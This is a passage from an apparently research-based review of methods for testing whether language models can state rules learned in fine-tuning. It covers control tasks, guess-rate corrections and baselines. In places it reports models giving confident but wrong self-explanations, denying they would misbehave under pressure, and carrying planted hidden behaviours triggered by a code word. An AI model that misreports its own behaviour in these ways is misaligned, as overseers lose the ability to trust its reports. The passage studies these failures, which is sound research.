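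Over 24 tasks, instructions written by InstructGPT, OpenAI's best instruction-following model at the time, averaged 43.6 out of 100. Those written by people averaged 66.4, and those written by the original GPT-3 averaged 6.5.

Execution accuracy depends on the model that follows the instruction as well as on the instruction. InstructGPT described the task of forming plurals as "Add 's' to the end of each word", which is wrong for many nouns, but the model following this instruction often gave the right plural anyway, in one case turning "life" into "lives". For antonyms, InstructGPT's most common instruction was "Reverse the input", which could mean reversing the word's meaning, but the model following it spelled the word backwards. In another task, putting sentences into the passive, GPT-3's phrase "The friend wrote the following output:" often led the model following it to do the task correctly.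 The phrase scored better than InstructGPT's attempts to describe the task.

A description can work well on models even if a person learns nothing from it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and trained only the numbers that represent this word, linking it to one-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking the model for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different model, the same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4. No person would guess from "lack" that the new word meant brevity, so if people are to use a description, a person or a judge has to read it as well.

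Researchers can also use this kind of score to search for a description. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a program generates many candidate sentences and keeps those that best help a model predict 256 of the training examples. This may produce an accurate description, but because the search selects for a high score, its high score is weaker evidence that a model can describe what it learned when asked.

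### Predicting the model's own answers

Execution accuracy compares the second model's outputs with the correct answers. If the trained model makes mistakes, an accurate description of its behavior should reproduce them too. To test this, researchers ask a reader, usually another model, to predict the trained model's outputs on new inputs, with and without its explanation. They measure how informative the explanation is by how much it improves the predictions.

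Recent results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, for every model tested, the model's explanations helped another model predict its answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no such benefit from the explanations of Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. After these two models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The settings may account for some of the difference. *Would this change your answer?* covers unusual behavior and mistakes in open-ended conversations, where a reader has less information to predict from than in a standard question with a fixed set of answers.

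The reader may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how a text classifier would label biographies, reviews and other texts. On several datasets, these readers scored above 0.7 out of 1 without seeing any explanation or example, largely by working out the label themselves. In one test on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, an explanation that listed terms such as "teeth" and "dentistry" as signs of the label "dentist" earned the same average score as one that listed only terms such as "professor" and "Ph.D." as signs against it. Replacing the class names with neutral labels such as "Class_0" let an explanation score highly just by revealing which name belonged to which label.

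For the mip task, the reader would predict labels from the trained model's description, with extra weight on numbers the model gets wrong. The nonsense labels help because a reader without the description has no reason to connect "mip" with any particular digit.

### Two correct wordings of the capture rule

Even a reliable judge can make mistakes if it has only one version of the rule. In Hot Square Capture, a piece can capture only from a hot square, one whose column and row numbers add up to an even number. The other squares are cold. A piece moves one square along a row or column, which changes the sum by one, so every move goes from hot to cold or from cold to hot.

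A piece capturing from a hot square therefore always captures a piece on a cold one. "You can capture only from a hot square" and "you can capture only a piece on a cold square" permit the same captures. With White on b2 and Black on b3, White can capture under both wordings and Black under neither, because b2 is hot and b3 is cold.

An experimenter can confirm this by counting. The board has 24 pairs of neighboring squares. Either piece can be on either square, and either player can be next to move, so the pieces stand side by side in 96 positions. The player to move is on a hot square in 48 of them, and both wordings allow a capture in exactly those 48.

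A model that replied "you can capture only a piece on a cold square" would have stated the rule correctly. But a judge given only the official wording might mark the reply wrong because it names a different piece's square from the one in that wording. Such grading errors probably do not explain the failures that Ryd's team reported, since the explanation they quote, which refers to a square between the two pieces, is wrong under any wording. They could matter a great deal for a more capable model that gives a correct but unexpected answer.

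The mip rule can also be worded unexpectedly, as "a mip is a number that gets larger when you write it backwards". The lookup task can too, because "subtract the smaller from the larger" means the same as "take the absolute difference".

The safest way to compare two such rules is to turn both into programs and run them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, does this in a benchmark based on the card game Eleusis, in which players work out a secret rule about which cards are allowed. A language model translates each proposed rule into code. A program then simulates 100 random continuations of the game and accepts the proposal if it allows the same cards as the secret rule in all of them. Suppose the secret rule is "same color as the previous card" and the first card was red. Only red cards can follow, so the program also accepts "red cards only". This comparison doesn't depend on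 wording, though the translation can introduce errors. For Hot Square Capture, the program could check all 480 positions instead of random samples.

How often this matters depends on the task. Sherburn and colleagues looked through hundreds of descriptions for accurate ones that differed from the expected rule and found none. But unintended rules were common in the puzzles Beger and colleagues used.

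Two wordings that agree on every position can still describe different procedures. One model might check the moving piece's square, and another the attacked piece's square. Both wordings deserve full marks if the question was about the rules, but if it was about how the model chooses its moves, only one of them may be true, and we couldn't tell which from ordinary games. Allowing diagonal captures could give a clue. A capture from b2 to c3 would start and end on hot squares, so the official wording would allow it and the other would not. But the model never trained on diagonal moves, so its answer might only show how it guesses in an unfamiliar game.

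## Why a familiar control task can mislead

Ryd's team expected the models to succeed at only one of its four tasks, sorting. The argument for including such an easy control has three steps.

The model surely has the words to describe sorting, because people have written about it at length. If we train the model to sort and then ask for the rule, a sound test should find that it can state the rule. If it can't, we have no reason to expect it to state the rule of a harder task, such as an invented board game.

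This is a good reason to include an easy task, but the task can mislead an experimenter who treats a pass as evidence that the model reported something it learned in training.

### Where the argument holds and where it fails

The models could already describe sorting before the training began, and a model can describe a skill without having it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of seven models, including GPT-4o, on 32 concepts. These models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time, but often failed to use the concepts they had defined correctly. A model that had learned nothing from its sorting examples could presumably still explain sorting.

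A model that can report what it learned should pass the sorting test, but so should one that can't if it makes the obvious guess. If a model reports the rule it learned with probability *r*, and otherwise guesses that rule with probability *g*, it answers correctly with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*g*. For an obvious rule, *g* might be 0.9. A model that never reports what it learned (*r* = 0) would then answer correctly 90 percent of the time, and one that reports it half the time (*r* = 0.5) would answer correctly 95 percent of the time. With fifty answers from each, an experimenter could hardly tell them apart. If *g* were only 0.05, the same two models would answer correctly 5 and 52.5 percent of the time.

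Failing a familiar control task is more informative than passing it, because a model can pass by guessing. If a model keeps failing to name an obvious rule, the setup is probably at fault. Sherburn and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry in their own test. They consider a high score necessary but not sufficient for faithful explanation, since the rule a model states may just be the likeliest continuation given its pretraining data. They treat a low score as a sign that the model's explanations are not faithful, but this inference is safe only if a control has shown that the test works.

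The last step, inferring from failure on an easy task that harder ones are hopeless, is the weakest. In the arithmetic functions experiment in *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 defined x − 1 correctly about 65 percent of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, as if it had learned that the function added a small number but could not state which one. In a separate run with larger constants, the same model could define x + 883. It had received some extra kinds of training on that function, so x − 1 is the fairer comparison with x + 5.

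Treutlein and colleagues do not know the reason. They suggest several, including the way the model splits text into tokens, the influence of the other functions in the same training run, and noise. An experimenter who had used x + 5 as the only control would have given up too early, so it is better to use several easy rules as controls than one.

A model can also pass a familiar control without reporting what it learned. For example, it can guess the rule, describe a skill it had before training, or repeat what people have written about the task.

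### Added Table Lookup

Ryd's team ran into the guessing problem themselves with "Added Table Lookup", a variant of the lookup task in which the model has to add the two numbers from the first table instead of subtracting one from the other.

After training, the model correctly stated the rule a substantial fraction of the time, but it had guessed the same rule at a similar rate before any training. The team realized this later. The result had first looked like a success because the model seemed to have named a step it had learned from examples.

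They give no exact figures for the two rates, so there may have been a small improvement. The comparison also doesn't prove that the trained model was still guessing. The model might have given the same answer as before for a new reason, which this test could not have shown.

The setup makes addition easy to guess. The two letters give two numbers, but the color table needs only one, and adding them is probably the first idea most people would have. The team suspects that the sorting result has the same explanation. Treutlein and colleagues similarly worried that a model asked to define an unknown function might sometimes answer "x + 14", whatever it was trained on.

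### Exposure and salience

Two properties of a rule matter here. Exposure is how much the rule appeared in the model's pretraining data, and salience is how readily the model gives the rule as an answer to the particular question the experimenter asks. Addition and subtraction both have high exposure, but addition is more salient in the lookup task, so exposure alone does not explain the problem with addition. Each guess names only one rule, so an untrained model that often guesses addition must guess subtraction less often.

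The table applies the distinction to tasks from the experiment by Ryd's team. Only the guess for addition is based on a measurement, and the other entries are judgments.

| Rule | Met in pretraining? | Likely first guess? |
|---|---|---|
| Put numbers in increasing order | Yes | Yes |
| Add the two numbers from the table | Yes | Yes |
| Subtract the smaller number from the larger | Yes | No |
| In Hot Square Capture, take the other piece by moving onto its square | Not for this game | Yes |
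| In Hot Square Capture, capture only from a hot square | No | No |

As the fourth row shows, even a game that nobody has written about can have rules that are easy to guess. Most board games with captures share the rule in that row, so a model could get it right without having learned anything about Hot Square Capture.

Exposure and salience also need different checks. For exposure, an experimenter can search the text that models train on. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which tests models on invented languages derived from English, describes such searches, including a Google search for key phrases from the prompts and a search of eight text collections for the longest match to the beginning of each string. For one rule, which had about 17 instructions, the search found a match for one instruction.

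Such searches cannot cover all the training data, because neither Meta nor OpenAI publishes the full set for the models that Ryd's team used. They also cannot measure salience. No search would have revealed that a model shown two tables and two letters tends to guess addition. Finding that out requires prompting the model before training it.

### Skills the model already had

Even if nobody could guess the rule, a familiar task might teach the model very little. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish between recognizing a task and learning one. A model recognizes a task when it uses the examples to select an ability it already has. It learns a task when it picks up a new connection between inputs and labels. When the researchers gave GPT-3 and two other model families examples in the prompt, recognition alone produced fairly good results.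 Learning improved with larger models and more examples, but recognition did not.

Fine-tuning is a different process, but the same distinction applies. Llama 3.1 8B could almost certainly sort short lists before Ryd's team trained it. The fine-tuning examples may have taught it mainly to answer with only a sorted list. If the model then says that it puts numbers in increasing order, its statement is true but describes an ability it already had.

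A model's accurate description of its own behavior on a familiar task may also fit nearly every other language model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro predict their own behavior in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. They also estimated how much of the reliably measurable variation in a model's behavior was specific to that model. The share was about 4 percent on a test of capability, where models largely found the same subjects hard, and up to about 97 percent on tests of whether AI agents follow policies.

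When the share is that small, a model could predict its own results well from knowing what AI systems in general find difficult. Most of the self-predictions seem to have drawn on this general knowledge. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behavior at 0.24, and their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did at least as well, at 0.28. This suggests that current models can give general answers to questions about themselves, and on a task like sorting, the general answer is correct. The result does not show that the models would fail to state a hidden rule they had learned, because nobody had trained them on one.

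The same problem has appeared in tests of a related technique, which uses one language model to translate the internal activity of another into words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined tests that others had used to judge such methods, with questions about familiar facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better of two methods answered 64 percent correctly on average, and so did the same model when it saw only the original text and none of the internal activity. With Ministral 8B, the model that saw only the text did better, by 68 to 61 percent.

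Li and colleagues then built a test in which the two models had learned different things. When the translating model had learned something that the other had not, it tended to answer from its own knowledge. The familiar questions could not have exposed this, because both models had learned the same answers.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A model can also describe a familiar task by repeating how people say they do it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known example, from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The researchers built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, made of "features" that often respond to something a person can recognize, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model added two numbers.

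Researchers found that the model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path used only the last digits, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

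The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. They also checked the longer conversation and found the same set of features behind the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues' explanation for the mismatch is that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through weight adjustments that made its answers more accurate. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that the model had to learn mental arithmetic without any such explanations to guide it, so it developed its own strategies.

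If addition were the control task, a judge model with the schoolbook method as its answer key would probably give this reply full marks. The model does know the rule, since it can add, but its account of its procedure doesn't match what the researchers found in the network. Sorting carries the same risk. A model asked how it sorted a list might say that it repeatedly found the smallest remaining number and wrote it down, because textbooks describe sorting this way.

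The addition case is also limited evidence, because it is a single exchange with a model that is now two years old. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures a small fraction of what the network does. They could therefore have missed a step that works like carrying.

Later work on other models supports part of the account. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of features in Llama 3.1 8B, including some that track the last digit of the sum and others that track the tens digit. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for carrying directly in Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Dalton could easily tell from the network's activity which columns had a carry.

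Dalton then tried to change the carry inside the network, using pairs of sums where this should change exactly one digit of the answer. One method produced the predicted answer in 12.5 percent of cases with the finished model and 1.6 percent with an earlier version, and another method never produced it. The model may not use the carry information that Dalton found, or it may use it in a form that these methods could not change. A model that says it "carried the 1" might therefore be partly right, but nobody can yet check this reliably.

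A test can avoid recitation by asking about something that people have never described doing. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not have done. They then asked an older Gemini model about its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is and has no direct human equivalent. In one example at a low setting, the model correctly estimated that its temperature was low, though it could have inferred this from the style of its own writing. This question avoids imitation of human accounts but does little to rule out guessing, because it offered only two options, "high" and "low".

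### What a familiar control is good for

Without a familiar control, a failure on a new task is hard to interpret. If a model can't state the capture rule of Hot Square Capture, it may lack access to what it learned, it may have misunderstood the question, or fine-tuning may have left it unable to talk about the subject. A pass on an easy control task shows that the question makes sense, that the judge accepts a correct answer, and that a model can still write one after this kind of training.

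Training may damage a model. In the recipe experiment, Agarwal also tested the model's knowledge with questions that were not about itself. Its score fell from 93 percent before training to 36 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 14 percent after reinforcement learning. Agarwal attributes the second drop to the model learning to suppress the ingredients' names everywhere, instead of learning a restriction on its own recipes. A model that suppresses those names would report its restriction badly regardless of what it knew about itself.

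A control can detect such damage only if its training resembles the main task's training. After their long training on chess, the models struggled to explain anything about the game, so a failure to justify a move may just be part of that wider problem, as Ryd's team acknowledges. Success on sorting doesn't rule this out, because it followed less training. A closer check would be to ask the chess-trained model something easy about chess, such as how a knight moves.

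To test whether a model reports what it learned, the experimenter needs to pair the familiar task with one that is harder to guess. The two lookup tasks are suitable. One copy of the model would learn to add and another to subtract, with the same kinds of tables, the same prompts and the same amount of training. The experimenter would then ask both copies the same question about the rule. If both say that they add, the first copy's correct answer was probably a guess. If each names its own operation, the answers depend on what the copies learned.

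This comparison draws on a requirement that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* calls grounding, which is that a description would change if the thing it describes were different. An accurate description can fail this requirement. For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because it was trained to say so.

Sorting could also be paired with a task in which a second copy of the model learns to order numbers by their last digit. That rule would leave the list 42, 7, 88, 19 unchanged. Decreasing order would be a weaker choice because it is an easy second guess.

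## Measuring what a model could say without having learned it

An experimenter can test whether guessing contributes to a model's answers by comparing a copy that learned to add with one that learned to subtract. To estimate how much it contributes, the experimenter has to measure the guess rate and correct for it.

### Correcting a score for guessing

As before, let *g* be the guess rate and *r* the share of answers in which the trained model reports what it learned. If it guesses in the rest exactly as it did before training, the share of correct statements after training is

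*A* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*g*.

The experimenter can measure *A* and *g* and wants to know *r*. Subtracting *g* from both sides gives *A* − *g* = *r*(1 − *g*), so

*r* = (*A* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

The formula gives the fraction of wrong answers that training turned into correct ones. Before training, a share 1 − *g* of the answers was wrong, and training lowered that share by *A* − *g*.

In one invented case, a model names addition in 60 of 100 answers before training and 70 of 100 afterwards. Wrong answers fall from 40 to 30, so *r* is 10/40. In a second invented case, a model states the capture rule of Hot Square Capture in 2 of 100 answers before training and 70 of 100 afterwards. Wrong answers fall from 98 to 30, so *r* is 68/98.

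| Rule | *g* | *A* | *r* | 95 percent range for *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two numbers | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.04 to 0.54 |
| Capture only from a hot square | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.60 to 0.79 |

The last column allows for chance variation in two sets of 100 answers. The addition result is compatible with a model that never reports what it learned. A guessable rule leaves few wrong answers for training to correct, so small chance differences in either count change the estimate a lot. Choosing a rule that models seldom guess therefore takes far fewer answers than correcting for one that they guess often. Estimating *r* to within 0.05 would take about 3,300 answers before training and 3,300 after it for addition, but only about 340 of each for the capture rule.

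These ranges are too narrow if all the answers come from one trained copy. They treat the answers as independent, but a second training run on the same data can turn out differently. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues trained at least ten copies of GPT-3.5 for each task and calculated their error bars from the differences between copies.

Vision researchers use the same formula. In one set of results covered by *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, people had to identify a target from 25 possibilities, so the guess rate was 4 percent. An open question to a language model has no fixed list of possible answers, so the experimenter has to measure the guess rate or assume one. Sherburn and colleagues assumed 50 percent for their two-choice questions, which is justified only if the model favors neither option.

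Treutlein and colleagues found such a bias when they wrote multiple-choice questions asking which country a hidden city was in. They wanted the wrong options to be nearby countries, but if they listed a country with its closest neighbors, even an untrained model tended to pick the one in the middle. For Paris, they therefore offered the countries around Belgium: France, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Germany and the United Kingdom.

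### Where the correction goes wrong

The formula treats every answer as either a full report or a blind guess, but a model can know part of a rule, as GPT-3.5 seemed to with x + 5. Suppose a model has learned only that a function adds a whole number from 1 to 5, and picks one of the five at random. It will answer x + 5 a fifth of the time. If *g* is close to zero, *r* is about 0.2, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model can sometimes report the constant. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers* uses the correction, but says it makes sense for yes-or-no tasks and not for identifying a target, which is closer to stating a rule.

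Training can also change the guesses themselves. A model that has seen thousands of examples containing numbers may be more likely to guess arithmetic, whatever the operation was. Or the training may damage the model so that it rarely produces a sensible guess. In Agarwal's recipe experiment, the model named fewer of the banned ingredients after training than before. The formula would give a negative share here, which is impossible and a sign that the guesses changed.

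Fine-tuning may also make a model more likely to commit to an answer. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of the faintest light that mice can see, contrasts two theories of false alarms. In high-threshold theory, they come from random guessing, which the formula removes. Signal detection theory attributes them to the observer's criterion, roughly how much evidence it needs before it responds, so a mouse that lowers its criterion will report more lights without seeing any better. Similarly, a language model might favor addition before fine-tuning but say that it doesn't know, then name addition once fine-tuning has taught it always to give an answer.

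### When the untrained model will not answer

Putting the question to the untrained model is the obvious way to measure *g*, but Treutlein and colleagues found that refusals made that model's score artificially low. An untrained model asked which city "City 50337" stands for, for example, will usually refuse to answer because it has never come across the name.

This can matter a lot. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the untrained model refuses 90 times out of 100 and says "Paris" in 5 of the other 10 answers, so the measured guess rate is 0.05. Fine-tuning then teaches the model nothing about the city but stops it refusing, and it now says "Paris" 50 times out of 100. The formula gives (0.50 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.47, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the model reports what it learned in nearly half its answers. But the untrained model already said "Paris" in half the cases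 where it didn't refuse. If *g* is set to that rate, 0.50, then *r* is zero.

Refusals also hid any guesses about Hot Square Capture, since both models Ryd's team used responded before training that they did not know its rules. A guess rate of zero is probably close to the truth for the rule about hot squares, but it is almost certainly too low for an ordinary rule, such as taking a piece by moving onto its square, which a model that guessed would often get right. Added Table Lookup did not have this problem, because the untrained model answered with guesses.

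One remedy is to leave refusals out of the count. In the example above, that would leave only ten answers to estimate *g* from, and a model may refuse less often on questions where it strongly favors one answer. Another remedy is to force an answer. For one multiple-choice question, Treutlein and colleagues adjusted the untrained models' output to allow only the letters A to E. GPT-3.5 gave the right letter a probability of about 20 percent, the same as random choice, and GPT-4 gave it substantially less.

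A model forced to give an answer will give one even when it has nothing to report. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained small add-ons that make a fine-tuned model describe its own hidden behavior. They trained the add-ons on general questions whose answers already began with words such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual". They tested the method on eight fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025. Seven copies had a planted behavior, such as switching to French after a rare code word. The eighth had none, so anything unusual it reported about itself would be made up.

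Methods of this type often produce invented reports. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that the introspection adapters of Shenoy and colleagues described a wrong behavior more than 95 percent of the time on the behaviors that the adapters almost never reported correctly. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own add-on roughly halved the rate of invented reports. They also tracked its reports during fine-tuning and found that correct ones appeared as the model acquired the behavior. An early version of the trained model is a useful baseline because it has seen some of the same data but has not yet learned the behavior being asked about.

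Newer models can also be reluctant to answer without refusing outright. In two of the nine evaluations that Blandfort and Pawar used, models almost always denied that they would give in to a user or misbehave under pressure. Asking the same question about AI agents in general removed most of this understatement. An experimenter who counted only refusals would have missed the problem.

### Asking about the wrong name

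*Connecting the Dots* has a baseline that avoids refusals because it uses the trained model. In the Functions task, one copy of GPT-3.5 learned 19 functions, each with its own random name. Suppose the name "rkadzu" belongs to x + 14. The score for this function is the share of answers that give x + 14 when the question is about "rkadzu", and the baseline is the share that give it when the question is about a name picked at random from the others in the same run. If the model tends to answer "x + 14" whatever the name, the score will be no higher than the baseline.

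Treutlein and colleagues calculate that this baseline averages 1/19, or about 5 percent, if the model always answers with one of the 19 definitions. If the experimenter asks about every name once, each answer is one definition, so the 19 definitions' shares of the answers add up to 1 and average 1/19. This is true even if the model says "x + 14" every time, because that definition then has a share of 1 and the other 18 have a share of 0.

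If the model sometimes gives an irrelevant answer, the average drops below 1/19 and becomes easier to beat. For example, when a random name began with "py", GPT-3.5 sometimes replied with the kind of text that Python prints to identify a function in memory.

The score and the baseline come from the same model after the same training, so refusals, damage and new habits affect both. The comparison measures only whether the model has connected a particular name with a particular function. A model that had learned which 19 functions were in use, but not which name belonged to which, would score no better than the baseline.

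The method needs several rules to shuffle, but a game such as Hot Square Capture has only one set of rules and one name. The team faced this problem in a task without names, where each copy of the model learned a different pair of functions, so they compared each copy's answer with the pairs that other copies had learned. This could also work for a board game if the experimenter trained some copies to capture from hot squares and others to capture from, say, the edge of the board. The guess rate for the first group would then be how often the second group describes the hot-square rule.

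Random values can make such a comparison unnecessary. Plunkett and colleagues drew preference weights at random, so a model that guessed them would on average have produced a correlation of zero.

### The five tasks in *Connecting the Dots*

Treutlein and colleagues published their experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in June 2024. In each of the five tasks, many training examples together reveal something that no single example states. The models then answer direct questions about it without examples in the prompt and without writing out their reasoning.

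| Task | One training example | What the model has to state |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance or direction between "City 50337" and a known city | The real name of the city |
| Coins | The result of one flip of a named coin | How biased the coin is |
| Functions | What a named function returns for one number | A definition of the function |
| Mixture of Functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions are in use |
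| Parity Learning | Whether the sum of several named variables, each 0 or 1, is odd or even | The value of one variable |

In Locations, the hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, so the model could not succeed by noticing which cities were nearby. The team also added random errors of up to 200 kilometers to the distances, so the figures would not match any the model had memorized. After about 25,000 examples, GPT-3.5 estimated the distance to other faraway cities with an average error of 283 kilometers.

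The model named the hidden city correctly 56 percent of the time, excluding refusals. A model that always named one of the five cities without knowing which was which would score 20 percent. With *g* set to 20 percent, the formula gives an *r* of 0.45. The model could also use what it had learned. It gave the right answer a probability of 57 percent when asked to pick a common food from the hidden city, with the other options coming from neighboring countries. GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at questions about the cities.

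The 56 percent figure applies to cities that a model readily names. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to other places in Turkey. The team chose famous cities to avoid this problem. A model's existing bias toward certain answers can therefore hide learning as well as be mistaken for it, and a model may be unlikely to state a rule with a very low guess rate even after learning it.

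The Functions task used 96,000 training examples. The team graded each definition by running it as a program and checking its output for a range of numbers, so an unusual but correct wording would pass. GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions, but it struggled with the two affine functions, 3x + 2 and −5x + 3, which multiply the input and then add a constant. The model could also work backwards from an output to an input, although every training example ran from input to output.

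Mixture of Functions was harder because the model had no name to attach what it learned to. Each copy trained on two of the five functions x + 5, 3x, x − 1, half of x rounded down, and the remainder after dividing x by 2. Each example showed three inputs and their outputs from one of the two functions, and nothing indicated that there were only two. The copies learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. They then had to pick the two functions from a list of all five, and an answer counted as correct only if it was exactly those two. GPT-3.5 did poorly, though better than the baseline.

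The copies also beat the baseline when asked how many functions were in use. The team could not compare different copies on this question, because the right answer was two for all of them. This was the question for which they forced the untrained models to choose a letter.

### What a baseline can reveal in the other two tasks

In Coins, each copy of the model learned about four coins. Two were fair, one favored heads and one favored tails. In half of the copies, the biased coins landed on their favored side 70 percent of the time, and in the other half 80 percent. The team then asked which was more likely in 100 flips, 70 heads or 80.

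Every copy preferred 80, including those trained on the 70 percent coins, so a test of only the copies trained on the 80 percent coins would have shown nothing but correct answers. The probabilities still contained information about the coins, because copies trained on the 80 percent coins gave 80 a higher probability than the others did. From this difference, Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coins a copy had seen for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4. Telling the two kinds of coin apart with 90 percent reliability takes at least 122 flips, so the copies must have combined evidence from many examples.

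The correct answer was also less certain in this task than in the others, because the copies learned the wrong bias. For a coin that landed heads 80 percent of the time, their predictions implied a chance of heads of over 90 percent. The team rescored the answers against the learned biases. On questions that asked the copies to state the exact bias in their own words, rescoring lowered GPT-3.5's score and raised GPT-4's, so it did not settle whether the copies were describing the planted bias or the learned one.

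In Parity Learning, four of the eight variables were 1 and four were 0. GPT-3.5 gave the correct value an average probability of 80 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, so *r* is 0.6. Two versions of Llama 3, an open model from 2024, also beat the baseline. On direct questions, the version with 8 billion parameters did better than the one with 70 billion.

Some of the other questions in this task required a word, such as "True" or "False". The fine-tuned models often gave a number instead, probably because they had seen only 0 and 1 as answers in training. This could push a model's score below the 50 percent expected from guessing, even when it had learned the right value. The team therefore counted only answers of the right type in their overall comparison.

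### Large constants

Functions such as x − 1 are common in the code and textbooks used in pretraining. Treutlein and colleagues considered whether GPT-3.5 could define them only because it had already seen many examples of their definitions and outputs. They repeated the experiment with 20 new functions that added or subtracted a constant, most with constants drawn at random between −1,000 and 1,000. The model did well even on functions such as x + 883.

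Randomly guessing a whole number in that range would be right about once in 2,000 tries, so the correction for blind guessing is negligible. The shuffled baseline is higher, about 1 in 20, because the trained model may have learned which constants are in use. Either way, a familiar constant is not necessary for success. However, the check is narrow because every function in the new set was an addition or a subtraction. The model had to find only the constant, and a single example is enough to determine it. If the function turns 100 into 983, the constant is 883.

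Later work suggests that the model may have had the whole concept before training, even when it would never have guessed it. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the Locations and Functions tasks with Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. They used a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In several tasks, the added weights did little more than push the network's activity in one fixed direction, like a steering vector. Wang and colleagues suggest, as a "fuzzy hypothesis", that the model already represents a concept such as Tokyo or 3x + 2, and that training finds the direction that leads to it.

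If so, a high corrected score shows that the model learned in training which concept belongs to a name, but not that it learned a new concept. The score also depends on how the model was fine-tuned. When Wang and colleagues spread the added weights over all of Gemma's layers, the model could hardly answer any questions about the hidden city or function. When they added weights to only one early layer, it could answer questions about 3x + 2 with high accuracy.

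### "Control tasks" for probes

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also use the term "control task", but for almost the opposite thing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced this use. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to find out what information is there. For example, it might use the activity that a word produces to predict the word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. If the probe does this well, the network may have learned the parts of speech, or the probe may have learned them from its own training examples.

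To distinguish these possibilities, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used in the real task. A word kept its tag wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags had nothing to do with language, a probe could learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

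They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The results below are percentages for its first layer.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes label parts of speech almost equally well. But the one with a hidden layer, which can learn more complicated patterns, also memorizes random tags nearly as well as it learns the real ones. Its 97.3 percent accuracy on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about what ELMo has learned.

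Selectivity can also reverse a comparison. Probes on ELMo's second layer were 96.6 percent accurate, slightly less than probes on the first layer and hardly more than probes on a version of the network with an untrained, random part. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer seemed to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech, but the linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on that layer and only 20.6 on the partly random network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the second layer relied less on recognizing individual words and more on something ELMo had learned.

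Failure on the control task is the warning sign in a verbalization experiment, but in Hewitt and Liang's method the warning sign is success, because a probe that can memorize random tags is too powerful. Their control is closer to what this field calls a baseline. The 71.2 percent is the probe's accuracy on a separate task, memorizing arbitrary tags, and not the rate at which it guesses parts of speech correctly, so there is no reason to put it into the guessing formula as *g*.

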